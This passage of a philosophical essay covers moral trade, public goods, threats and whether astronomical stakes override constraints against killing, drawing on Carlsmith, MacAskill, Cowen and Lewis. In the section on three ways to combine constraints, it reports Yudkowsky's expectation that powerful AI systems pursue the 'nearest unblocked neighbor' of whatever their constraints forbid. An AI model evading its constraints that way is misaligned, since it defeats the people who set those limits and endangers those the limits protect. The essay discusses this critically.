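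Greater wealth might lead people to do good even where argument fails to persuade them. A person's wish for comfort is soon satisfied, while her wish to help others can absorb almost any sum, so even a weak altruist who became a billion times richer might give nearly everything away. But today's billionaires give relatively little. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. This is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges, and some billionaires may be planning to give later. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, however. Someone might want a thousand more copies of himself, galaxies as collector's items, or a larger art installation than his rival's.

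Patient people might also come to own most wealth, because they save while others spend. Altruists have reason to be patient, since saving lets them help more people later. But people can patiently pursue almost anything, including a mistaken ideology, and the most important decisions may come before the savers grow rich.

The essay's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, humans, aliens and AI systems might all discover them, but the truths would probably strike most people as very strange. People might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If there are no such truths, the right standard for each person may be what she would want after reflecting in her own way. Morality would then be much closer to what she already wants, but there would be little reason to expect different people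 to agree. Even two utilitarians could disagree about which experience is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. But people who would be content with a wide range of free and happy worlds need to agree only roughly.

Someone who expected little convergence in values might conclude that she should seize as much power as she could, since nobody else will want quite what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply by comparing two cases. In the first, nobody's values converge, she holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she held all the power. If a lifetime of scheming multiplied her power a hundredfold, the future would gain about a millionth of that full value. In the second, values converge broadly, so a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% of the best. She would match the gain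 from scheming by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand, and they think a dedicated person can do better than that. Her best plan therefore depends on how likely convergence is, but seeking power is attractive only if she would be far more successful at it than most people who try.

### Trading across moral views

A much smaller group might be enough if it could trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She would like him to stop eating meat, and he would like her to give more. She agrees to donate 1% of her income if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

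People can trade even when they oppose each other directly. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both think does good.

The gains could be much larger on a cosmic scale. Suppose people who care about joy and beauty hold 1% of all reachable resources, and the value of the future is proportional to the resources put to good use. The other owners want splendid lives close to the sun and have no interest in distant galaxies. They would trade 90% of their holdings for very little, perhaps a few pleasant sites near home that the minority owns. After this voluntary trade, the minority controls its original 1% plus 90% of the other 99%, or about 90% of everything, and each side has nearly all it wants.

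Now suppose the other owners are paperclip-lovers who want the last galaxy of paperclips as much as the first. They will sell a galaxy only for something that gets them at least as many paperclips. The minority has little to offer them, so the share put to good use stays near 1%.

Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could together create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each group wants the most value from every unit of matter, each group's ideal use of it will probably be very specific, and a compromise will lose most of the value on both views. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who value worship but honour different gods. Neither gains much from a deal with the other, but both could trade easily with a third person who cares mainly about the environment.

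When wants grow in proportion to resources, the outcome depends on how much the people with the right values own before any trade. Few people today have wants on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. The essay's guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among them as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then one in a hundred of the people competing for galaxies would be, and not all of those altruists would have the right values. On that guess, the 1% in the example isn't especially pessimistic.

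Moral trade also needs trust, because Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. Ord thinks people can handle this with receipts, occasional checks and deposits that a cheat would forfeit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts unbreakable. But Victoria also has to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Enforcing the contract can't establish that, and Paul may not know himself.

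Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation was safe. Someone who believes that lying and promise-breaking are wrong whatever the results is a more reliable partner, so her restraint may let her bring about more good through trade than someone who cares only about results.

### Goods that everyone values a little

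Trade between people with different views achieves little when everyone wants more and more private goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, describes a kind of deal that might still work. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill his galaxy with copies of himself, or with a civilization of happy people that everyone would be glad to have exist. Each values his own copies a thousand times as much as a happy civilization, and other people's copies hardly at all. Without an agreement, each makes copies. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million happy galaxies, which together are worth a thousand times as much to him as the copies.

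Forethought also models how people would divide $100 trillion. In the model, people want personal comforts up to a point. Beyond that, they value copies of themselves five billion times as much as shared goods.

| Who controls the money | Comforts | Copies of oneself | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
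| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into shared goods. This is enough to outweigh his preference for copies, but it would not be if only four billion people took part. The model therefore implies that spreading power widely is better, as long as people can coordinate. It also implies that the object of people's altruism matters more than its strength, because a tiny concern for the right thing is enough if billions of people share it.

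Each owner would most like everyone else to contribute while he keeps making copies. A contract that needs every owner's signature fails if one refuses. If only 90% need to sign, each owner can expect that his own signature won't make the difference. With advanced technology, he might even modify his own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would bother to ask him to contribute. Forethought looked for a voluntary scheme that solves this problem but did not find a convincing one. It currently prefers a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods they vote for.

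Nozick would call such a tax a violation of rights. An owner who voted for it might say she had consented, but the tax would also fall on people who don't value the shared good at all. So the mechanism Forethought trusts most to make fairly selfish people fund a good future requires more coercion than a strict defender of restraint allows.

One proposal avoids the tax but relies on a contested theory of choice. The universe may contain vast numbers of agents who decide in roughly the way you do. Whether you fund shared goods or keep your money, your choice is evidence that they will do the same, even though you can't influence them. On this reasoning, you can't expect to free-ride on their contributions. But if you think a choice should depend only on what it causes, this argument gives you no reason to contribute.

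There is also some evidence that people don't respond to prices as the model assumes. When donors learn that certain charities do an enormous amount of good per dollar, they very rarely give a larger share of their income. If people spend a fixed share on moral causes whatever the price, coordination won't increase that share. People might also pool their money for things that aren't valuable, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving vast regions of space empty. And some people may prefer smaller pools. A nationalist who values benefits to his country a hundred times as much as benefits to humanity would rather join a billion compatriots than ten billion people, because the smaller pool has a tenth as many contributors but he values each contribution a hundred times as much, which makes it worth ten times as much to him overall.

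The paperclip-lovers could take part only if they cared about something besides paperclips. If each also slightly liked music, several billion of them might fill most of their galaxies with music.

### Threats and other obstacles

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

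Carrying out a few threats could undo most of what trade achieves. Suppose trade leaves 90% of resources producing joy, and people use another 3% to carry out threats of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts the same as a unit of joy, the total is 87. If it counts ten times as much, at the top of MacAskill's range, the total is 60. At that same weight, using 10% on threats brings the total to −10, which is worse than an empty universe. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of what they own to people who make them.

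Restraint forbids coercion, so a world that practised it perfectly would contain no extortion. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone could agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because knowing about threats can make threats more likely. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that their series barely covers futures worse than nothing because they wanted a focused argument. He added that they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

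If nobody could make such threats, they think trade would bring about a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Other things could still prevent the trades. If a handful of people hold all the power, the right moral view may have no supporter among them. A majority could ban something that a minority values above everything else, or people might vote to show loyalty to their group. While people still lack ordinary comforts, a bargain can satisfy them with few resources, but once they are enormously rich, they may want more galaxies. This is a reason to bargain early, and it counts against the proposals to postpone decisions about who owns space.

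Moorhouse and MacAskill leave conquest out of their account. In a note to *Better Futures*, MacAskill explains that they see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force.

### If nobody aims at the good

Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. Perhaps joy and beauty could also spread as people pursue their own interests.

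A law-abiding world would plausibly become good without anyone steering it if its value were the sum of everyone's wellbeing and if goodness were a quality of experience that people tend to recognize when they feel it. People who wanted the best for themselves would then discover the same wonderful experiences and fill the world with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these ideas have some merit but that nobody should be confident of either. The best experiences may also need a very different kind of mind. A bat can't find out what human life is like and remain a bat, and a selfish person has no reason to create a better sort of being that he could never become.

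Without those two assumptions, self-interest and the overall good diverge in familiar ways. A selfish person gains nothing by creating happy strangers on a distant planet, but he may gain from creating digital servants with bad lives. If wild nature has value that benefits nobody, he has no reason to preserve it.

Some goods might still appear as by-products. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, and most involve satisfying somebody's preferences. If these are good in themselves, a selfish civilization will contain a lot of good. But people who want something only as a means stop when they have enough. Someone who buys books to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. So self-interest might be enough to avoid an empty future, as long as the people pursuing it can feel anything, but it would probably produce a future well short of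 near-best.

### Can goodness compete?

These arguments assume that people who care about joy and beauty will keep whatever share they start with. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether they would. He supposes that AI systems do all the work and reliably serve their owners' values, as a hired guard protects your children because you love them. The owners don't have to compete as workers, but their values might still lose.

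Carlsmith separates two dangers that people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race in which both sides spend more on weapons than they would like and would be better off if they agreed to stop. Better technology may make such agreements easier. The second, harder problem arises when good values are a handicap even without this waste. Optimists rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from Paul Christiano and which says that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can acquire resources in the same way and then use them for happiness instead of paperclips.

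The assumption may fail against agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which Carlsmith calls locusts. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximizer can do the same without destroying the resources they hoped to use, so those two could agree to slow down. The locust has no reason to join them, because it wants to burn the galaxy.

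A small difference in growth rates can produce a large difference in wealth if it lasts. Suppose two groups own equal amounts. One reinvests all its income, and its wealth grows by 2% a year. The other spends part of its income on music, and its wealth grows by 1%. After 500 years, the first group owns about 138 times as much as the second, although both have obeyed every law.

This could explain how Carlsmith's lawful world might lose all its sentient agents. He compares consciousness to the holidays that a very demanding employer refuses to give. If unconscious machines do the same work at lower cost, firms that use them will grow faster than firms that don't. Under Hanson's trusted system of law and trade, the courts would enforce every contract while this happened. When an audience member suggested that markets reward people for giving others what they want, Carlsmith answered that markets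 respond to whoever has money. Two unconscious agents, one maximizing staples and the other paperclips, could trade with each other very profitably.

Good values may bring other handicaps. A decent agent won't lie or steal, takes time to reflect, and spends resources protecting fragile humans and keeping its own values from drifting. Well-enforced law removes the first handicap by forbidding everyone to lie and steal, but the others remain because it is legal to be hasty or indifferent.

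A reader of the talk thought Carlsmith overestimated the danger. The reader saw about an 80% chance that space warfare favours the defender, and so expected that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are that defence has the advantage. Even if it does, defence protects only the galaxies that people already hold. The reader also warned that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want time to reflect.

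The locusts' world might not be worthless either. To keep winning, they would need spaceships, intelligence and some ability to cooperate, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and he thinks kindness to the weak would be unlikely to survive, since it brings no advantage. He suggests we might feel about such a world as people now feel about wild nature, which some find dreadful and others see as a mix of good and bad. He still thinks the locusts' world could be bad enough that nobody should simply allow it.

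A government could try to prevent this competition by forbidding anyone to create locusts, or by limiting how fast people reproduce, arm themselves and settle space. Carlsmith finds such measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The government might become tyrannical, or block all growth and discovery, as guilds and monopolies shut out newcomers. It would also need great foresight, because people can become locusts gradually. A firm that starts to value growth slightly for its own sake gains a slight advantage, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. And if alien locusts already exist, a civilization that had held back its own growth might lose to them, although Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are within reach.

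He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over this kind of competition, despite the dangers. A defender of restraint will find this hard to accept, because the locusts in a law-abiding world have harmed nobody and the galaxies they want to burn belong to no one. A government could outlaw burning galaxies before the locusts arrived, but it would have to justify the law by the value of what they would destroy, since none of their neighbours would have a complaint.

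## Whether very large stakes override constraints

Someone who cared enough about the galaxies might decide to kill the locusts before they broke any law. So much joy and beauty would be at stake that a few killings could seem minor by comparison. Anyone who promotes value on a cosmic scale may face this temptation, and the people around her will want to know whether she would resist it.

### A better use for people's atoms

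Carlsmith illustrates the worry by comparing a utilitarian with the paperclip maximizer. A classical utilitarian with the machine's power would also have a reason to kill everyone, since she could turn their atoms into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. She wouldn't hate anyone, and she would count each death as a loss, but she would expect the pleasure from the hedonium to more than outweigh it.

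Choosing a richer good than pleasure doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky hopes for a future full of what he calls Fun, but existing people aren't the most efficient arrangement of matter for Fun either, so anyone who wanted only to maximize it would have a reason to replace them. Yudkowsky doesn't think humans would do this. When he asked Lex Fridman to imagine escaping from the aliens' computer, he accepted that Fridman was presumably too nice to slaughter all the aliens on the way out.

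The charge is strongest against people who care only about the total. All human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the earth's mass, and the earth is a tiny part of twenty billion galaxies. Someone willing to give up even a tiny fraction of the best possible future could let everyone live and keep the whole solar system. The case is harder when people are in her way, perhaps because they own something she needs or would vote to stop her.

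The utilitarian's calculation also assumes that new lives can make up for lost ones. The economist Tyler Cowen defends a limited version of this idea in his book *Stubborn Attachments*. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that a builder could replace for $500,000, and Cowen thinks society should likewise move closer to valuing a life at what it costs to add a new one. In Cato Unbound's *When Economics Fails* (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard answers that people, unlike houses, cannot replace one another. It may be good that a child is born after somebody dies, but the child does not replace the person who died.

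Callard's answer explains why killing everyone would leave a loss that happier successors could not cancel. Someone could accept this and still think that enough new joy would outweigh the loss. Ruling that out requires Callard's further claim that human beings are inviolable, or some other constraint on killing them.

### Three ways to combine them

A person who wants both to promote value and to respect constraints has to decide how to combine the two. She might maximize value only among permitted acts, and so never kill an innocent person, however much good it would do. She might adopt a threshold constraint, which forbids killing unless enough is at stake. Or she might weigh violations against benefits, counting a killing as far worse than an ordinary death but still allowing large benefits to outweigh it.

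Suppose the threshold is a million lives, and the weighing approach counts each killing as a million deaths. The table shows which acts each approach allows.

| Proposed act | Permitted acts only | Threshold | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to save five | No | No | No |
| Kill one person to save 10 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kill 20 people to save 10 million | No | Yes | No |
| Take a 1% chance of killing one person to save 20,000 | Unclear | No | Yes |

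This simple threshold depends only on how many lives are at stake, so it makes no difference whether the agent kills one person or twenty. Someone who weighs the killings against the stakes counts twenty killings as 20 million deaths, and a 1% chance of one killing as 10,000 deaths. A threshold could rise with the number of victims and fall when the risk to them is small, but it would then work much like weighing.

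Weighing gives sensible answers in all four cases, but it is still open to the objection that it would permit killing everyone. If each killing counts as a million deaths, killing the 8.3 billion people now alive would count as 8,300 trillion. Someone who weighs this way would still have to approve if the killing secured ten thousand trillion happy lives that nobody could secure otherwise, because the gain would be larger.

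Maximizing among permitted acts avoids this result but creates another danger, because a determined maximizer will look for permitted acts that closely resemble forbidden ones. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky expects powerful AI systems to do this by pursuing the "nearest unblocked neighbor" of whatever their constraints forbid. An agent forbidden to kill anyone might buy all the farmland and stop selling food. Whoever wrote its constraints would have to foresee every such evasion, unless the agent also cared about the people the constraints protect.

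### One chance in a billion

In ordinary life, a constraint against killing that can be overridden only to save a million lives is very strict. It would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save a town of 50,000. But suppose a researcher believes that killing a rival would give her a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a future with ten thousand trillion happy lives. Her expected gain is ten million lives, ten times the threshold, so the constraint is overridden even though the killing will almost certainly achieve nothing.

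Carlsmith notes that threshold constraints therefore share some of utilitarianism's problem. Raising the threshold would not help much. If the constraint gave way only at a billion lives, a chance of just over one in ten million would still be enough for the researcher to override it. Capping the value of the future would help more. If no future could be worth more than 100 billion happy lives, her one-in-a-billion chance would be worth at most 100 such lives.

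She could also ignore tiny chances. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their case for prioritizing the far future might fail.

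They think that ignoring such chances may have too serious a drawback, and they cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It involves a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly smaller chance of success and a vastly larger prize than the one before. If each step lowers the chance by 1%, about 2,060 steps lead from certainty to one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must, at some step, refuse a slightly smaller chance of success, however much larger the prize.

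This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of choice, but less clearly one for a constraint on when people may harm someone. Courts convict people only when the evidence reaches a certain standard, and they don't lower the standard because a conviction would do more good. The rule that someone may kill only if doing so has a substantial chance of preventing a disaster could work the same way, even if nobody can say exactly where "substantial" begins.

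Such a rule would restrain individuals much more than governments, which have the most power to violate people's rights. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives $10,000 has a chance of only one in ten billion. People take precautions against risks as small as one in a million, such as the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride. A cut-off at that level would exclude the donor but not a government spending $1 billion. With ten thousand trillion lives at stake, the government's one-in-100,000 chance is worth 100 billion lives, far above the threshold.

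### High stakes and no serious constraint

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, on which effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They separate the claim that some options are best for the far future from the claim that people ought to choose them. To connect the two, they offer what they call a stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint is involved, and the permissions people have to favour their own interests are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
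2. The most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

Their clearest examples are how to divide a fixed charity budget and which career to pursue. A donor who moves her money from a local museum to research on pandemics doesn't rob or kill anyone. She may have to give up something she enjoys, but people already accept that emergencies can override larger personal permissions. In wartime, for instance, a person may lose the permission to live with her family or avoid serious danger.

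The argument's condition about constraints makes it much more modest than the charge against utilitarianism would suggest. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, might be wrong however much is at stake. They also deny that their argument would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, partly because constraints against atrocities are much closer to absolute than constraints against lying, and partly because people can almost always do a similar amount of good in another way. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

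The argument can therefore guide someone who maximizes value only among permitted acts. She would be unlikely to kill for the sake of the far future, but she might lie for it. Greaves and MacAskill think that comparatively minor constraints give way when a huge amount is at stake, and they give the example of lying to save a friend's life. Someone who sees her whole career as a contribution to the far future could excuse a small lie every week in the same way.

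Unruh rejects even the modest argument. She holds that the duty to help others is limited from the start, so a person who helps often enough has no further duty to choose whatever helps most. Richard Yetter Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the case of a person who can send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning stranger by pressing a button under his finger. This person could hardly excuse himself by saying he is committed to music and the rescue would not advance it. If he could press only one of two buttons, and the other would support the arts, some people might let him choose the arts. But if the first button would instead prevent a genocide, he clearly ought to press it.

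Chappell adds that good people want to act well, not just do their duty, so they would have reason to choose the better option even if Unruh were right about duty. A defender of restraint can accept this, because such a reason doesn't give anyone a complaint against a person who chooses otherwise. Chappell's buttons also save people who already exist. To extend the reasoning to happy people who would not otherwise exist, he argues that just as we can avoid creating a miserable life for the sake of the person who would have lived it, we can create a happy life for the sake of the person who would live it. Those who think a couple may decide not to have a happy child, but must not conceive one whose life would be agony, will doubt that the two cases match.

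Another objection concerns whether small benefits to different people add up. Suppose you can either save a dying patient or lower the risk of death by one in a billion for each of a trillion future people. The second option would save a thousand lives in expectation. But the patient stands to lose everything, and no future person has a strong complaint if you save him. On non-aggregative views, you should compare individuals' claims one by one, and so save the patient. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with these views and with partly aggregative ones, and traces the conflict to the principle about stakes, which Andreas Mogensen also examines in *Staking Our Future*. A reader commenting on Chappell's essay credited Mogensen with the objection that an outcome can be far better in total and still give people only a weak reason to bring it about.

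This would explain why the researcher may not kill her rival. He would lose his life, while each person who might benefit would gain at most a one-in-a-billion chance, and having more such people would not strengthen any one person's claim. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the view excuses too much. A Briton's decision whether to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects, but at least some Britons clearly had a duty to fight. They concede that such examples don't involve abandoning identified people whom the agent could have saved. The examples also don't involve killing an innocent person, so a defender of constraints can agree that small benefits add up to a duty to serve but deny that they add up to a permission to murder.

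### Growth within rights

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Cowen says that a society should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He values growth because it supports many other goods, including creativity, discovery and tolerance, and because small differences in growth compound. If the United States had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living. An extra two points a year would triple income after 55.5 years and multiply it by about 20,000 after 500 years.

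Cowen recognizes in his book that if people weighed rights against other values, the benefits of growth would outweigh them over a long enough period, and "in essence the rights would cease to be relevant" (quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Stubborn Detachments*). He therefore makes rights binding but keeps the list short. It covers various forms of murder, torture and abuse, but not Nozick's objection to most taxes.

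Cowen offers little argument for the rights themselves. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he says that torturing and slaughtering babies would be wrong even if it raised long-term growth, and that this belief rests on intuition. He calls his remarks on rights a placeholder. Callard complains that rights appear in both his premises and his conclusion, so the argument about growth doesn't support them. She is right about the structure, but a constraint that depended on growth would disappear when violating it produced more growth.

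Cowen does allow people to violate rights to prevent the end of the world. Caplan thinks this exception makes little practical difference, and he argues that Cowen should therefore be a pacifist, because modern war involves bombing innocent people. But the exception could matter a great deal to longtermists, who often work on preventing extinction. If it covers any reduction in the risk, the researcher can use it to justify killing her rival for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world. To keep the exception rare, Cowen would need to require a much higher probability.

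Cowen also argues that our ignorance of the distant future makes rights easier to respect. The Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments* illustrates this with a choice between a baby's life and $5 billion of national income. The baby might grow up to be a Hitler or a Mozart, and nobody can trace the effects of the lost income either. Since neither choice is clearly better in the long run, you may as well do the decent thing and spare the baby. But Cowen tells Wiblin that a large enough goal, such as making the future far richer, outweighs this uncertainty. If so, a rights violation that served the goal well enough would outweigh it too. Uncertainty therefore protects rights against gains of $5 billion but not against the gains Cowen cares about most, so he needs nearly absolute rights to rule out violations that would bring those gains.

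### Absolute constraints and small risks

If people always knew what their acts would do, truly absolute rights would settle whether very large stakes override constraints, because no stakes could override such rights. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) describes a case of Alan Gewirth's in which terrorists will blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, although thousands of innocent people will die.

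Most acts are less clear-cut because they carry only some chance of killing someone. An absolute constraint that forbade every such chance would rule out even a trip to buy milk. A constraint could instead forbid only acts whose risk exceeds some limit, but it is hard to say what the limit should apply to. If it applied to the risk imposed on each person, and were set at a one-in-a-million chance of death, a factory could release a gas that gave each of ten million people exactly that risk. The gas would kill ten of them on average, and almost certainly at least one.

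Suppose instead that the constraint forbids any act with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing at least one person. An engineer wants to carry out ten blasts, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of killing somebody. The constraint permits each blast on its own, but if she planned all ten as a single act, the chance of a death would be about one in 200 and the constraint would forbid it. Whether she may go ahead shouldn't depend on how she divides up her work. A limit on the total risk a person imposes over a lifetime would avoid this problem, but it might force an excellent surgeon to retire after a few hundred operations.

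An absolutist can answer that her constraint forbids people to aim at someone's death or torture but doesn't cover side effects. Gewirth's case fits this answer well, since Abrams could not torture his mother by accident. But a judge who jails a prisoner intends to punish him and may be wrong about his guilt. If intentionally punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, and any chance of innocence counts, courts could not punish anyone. If small chances don't count, the absolutist again needs a limit, this time on how large a chance can be ignored.

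Weighing a constraint against other considerations handles risk far more easily than treating it as absolute, because a small chance of a violation counts as a small fraction of a violation. But a constraint that can be weighed is easily overridden when the gains are astronomically large. A person could combine the two approaches by refusing ever to aim at an innocent person's death and weighing the ordinary risks that her other acts impose. She would still have to decide how sure a judge must be of guilt before convicting, but she could do so by asking what standard of proof is fair to the accused, without considering the long-run stakes.

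### Does keeping constraints pay?

Many consequentialists say they would keep constraints anyway, because people who break them for the greater good usually make things worse. Carlsmith lists several versions of this defence. A person may do better by choosing a good policy than by judging each case separately. She may need to correct for bias in her own favour, or she may lack the time and intelligence to work out all the effects of her actions.

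Bias alone does not justify a firm rule when the stakes are large. Suppose a hundred people are each sure that killing someone would save a million lives, and only one of them is right. If all of them act, they kill a hundred people and save a million. The rule against killing does better only if the mistaken killings also do great further harm. It would do better, for example, if each of the other 99 killings led to reprisals that killed 20,000 people, for a total of 1.98 million deaths.

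Mistakes on that scale are plausible when people try to direct the whole future. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit distant generations would probably have overlooked science and might have tried to spread Christianity by violence. Carlsmith adds that someone who takes over the world to find out whether she should have may learn the answer too late.

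Constraints also make cooperation possible. Carlsmith mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if he expects to be paid once they reach town. By then the traveller will have nothing to gain by paying, and the driver will leave him behind if he can tell that the traveller would break his promise. An agent who breaks promises whenever enough is at stake will have the same trouble finding partners for the projects that matter most. Decent societies also attract talent. Carlsmith points to the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis.

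Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's more mysterious account of niceness and civilization, in which Elua, a god of flowers and free love, stands for these values and Elua's enemies suffer "a surprising number of unfortunate accidents". Alexander admits he doesn't fully understand why Elua keeps winning. Part of the explanation may be that tolerance lets people with different values avoid the damage of fighting when they are about equally strong.

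That explanation is weakest in the case that first worried Carlsmith, where one agent is strong enough to take everyone's atoms and needs nobody's trust. He still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the practical benefits, because humans and AI systems with different values may have comparable power during important stages of the transition to advanced AI. Arrangements they make then could avoid giving anyone complete control.

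Carlsmith also warns that this defence can become a way to avoid hard choices. A consequentialist may hope that respecting constraints will always have the best results, but someone who really accepts a constraint accepts that keeping it will sometimes make the world worse. Suppose the researcher knew for certain that killing her rival would fill the galaxies with joy, that nothing else would, and that nobody would ever find out. Concerns about bias, reputation and trust would then give her little reason to spare him. If she spares him anyway because he has a claim not to be killed, she accepts that the galaxies will stay empty.

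## Whether the values of successors can be shaped without dominating them

A person who refuses to kill for the sake of joyful galaxies can still pursue them by influencing what later people want. She might teach children to love music, or choose the values of the minds that will settle distant stars. If she succeeds, the galaxies will fill with joy without any killing, because their inhabitants want it. But they would want it because she decided they should, and restraint seems to forbid imposing one's will on others.

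### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis raised this worry in his 1943 lectures *The Abolition of Man* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). His first examples were aeroplanes, radio and contraceptives. These inventions, often described as humanity's power over nature, also give some people power over others, because their owners can withhold them or use them as weapons, as bombers and propagandists do. Contraception also gives the living power over future people, who have no say in whether they will exist or, if their ancestors use it for selective breeding, in what they will be like.

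Lewis argued that each generation shapes its successors and resists its predecessors by changing what they left behind. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker. Even if they had wonderful machines, their ancestors would have decided how those machines were used. Within the generation with this power, a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would decide for billions of people.

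Letting more people decide helps less than one might hope. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On the abolition of man* that even a democratic, worldwide process would involve very few people compared with the number it affected. If all 8.3 billion people now alive voted on the values of ten trillion later people, those without a vote would outnumber the voters by about 1,200 to one.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but they have mostly failed. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children had been too obstinate to follow such plans. The Conditioners would succeed, and they would no longer consider themselves subject to the values they taught. Lewis believed in an objective morality, broadly shared across cultures, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who sincerely tells his son that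 it is sweet to die for one's country passes on a standard that binds them both, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it but finds such sons useful is more like a poultry-keeper raising birds for his own purposes.

Lewis thought that people who could manufacture a sense of duty could not appeal to duty when deciding which sense of duty to manufacture. They would have only their own impulses to go by, and those impulses would be kind only by luck. He concluded that without a belief in objective value, nobody can conceive of rule that isn't tyranny.

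Lewis's conclusion is too strong. If there are no objective values, his complaint applies to every parent who teaches a child to share, since she too can only be acting on her own preferences. Carlsmith adds that even if denying the Tao has frightening results, that is no evidence that the Tao exists. Someone who loves joy can decide against making her descendants love cruelty, because of the suffering it would cause. She is judging by her present values, but she isn't confused. Even if there are objective values, some ways of spreading them would still be wrong, which is why a Christian who is certain of her faith can condemn the Inquisition.

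### Bob's machine

Lewis's complaint about power needs a separate answer. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and will be very glad to exist. Creating Bob instead of Alice doesn't override anyone's existing values the way breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she slept would. Since large policies change who is born, most influence on distant generations resembles the choice between Alice and Bob.

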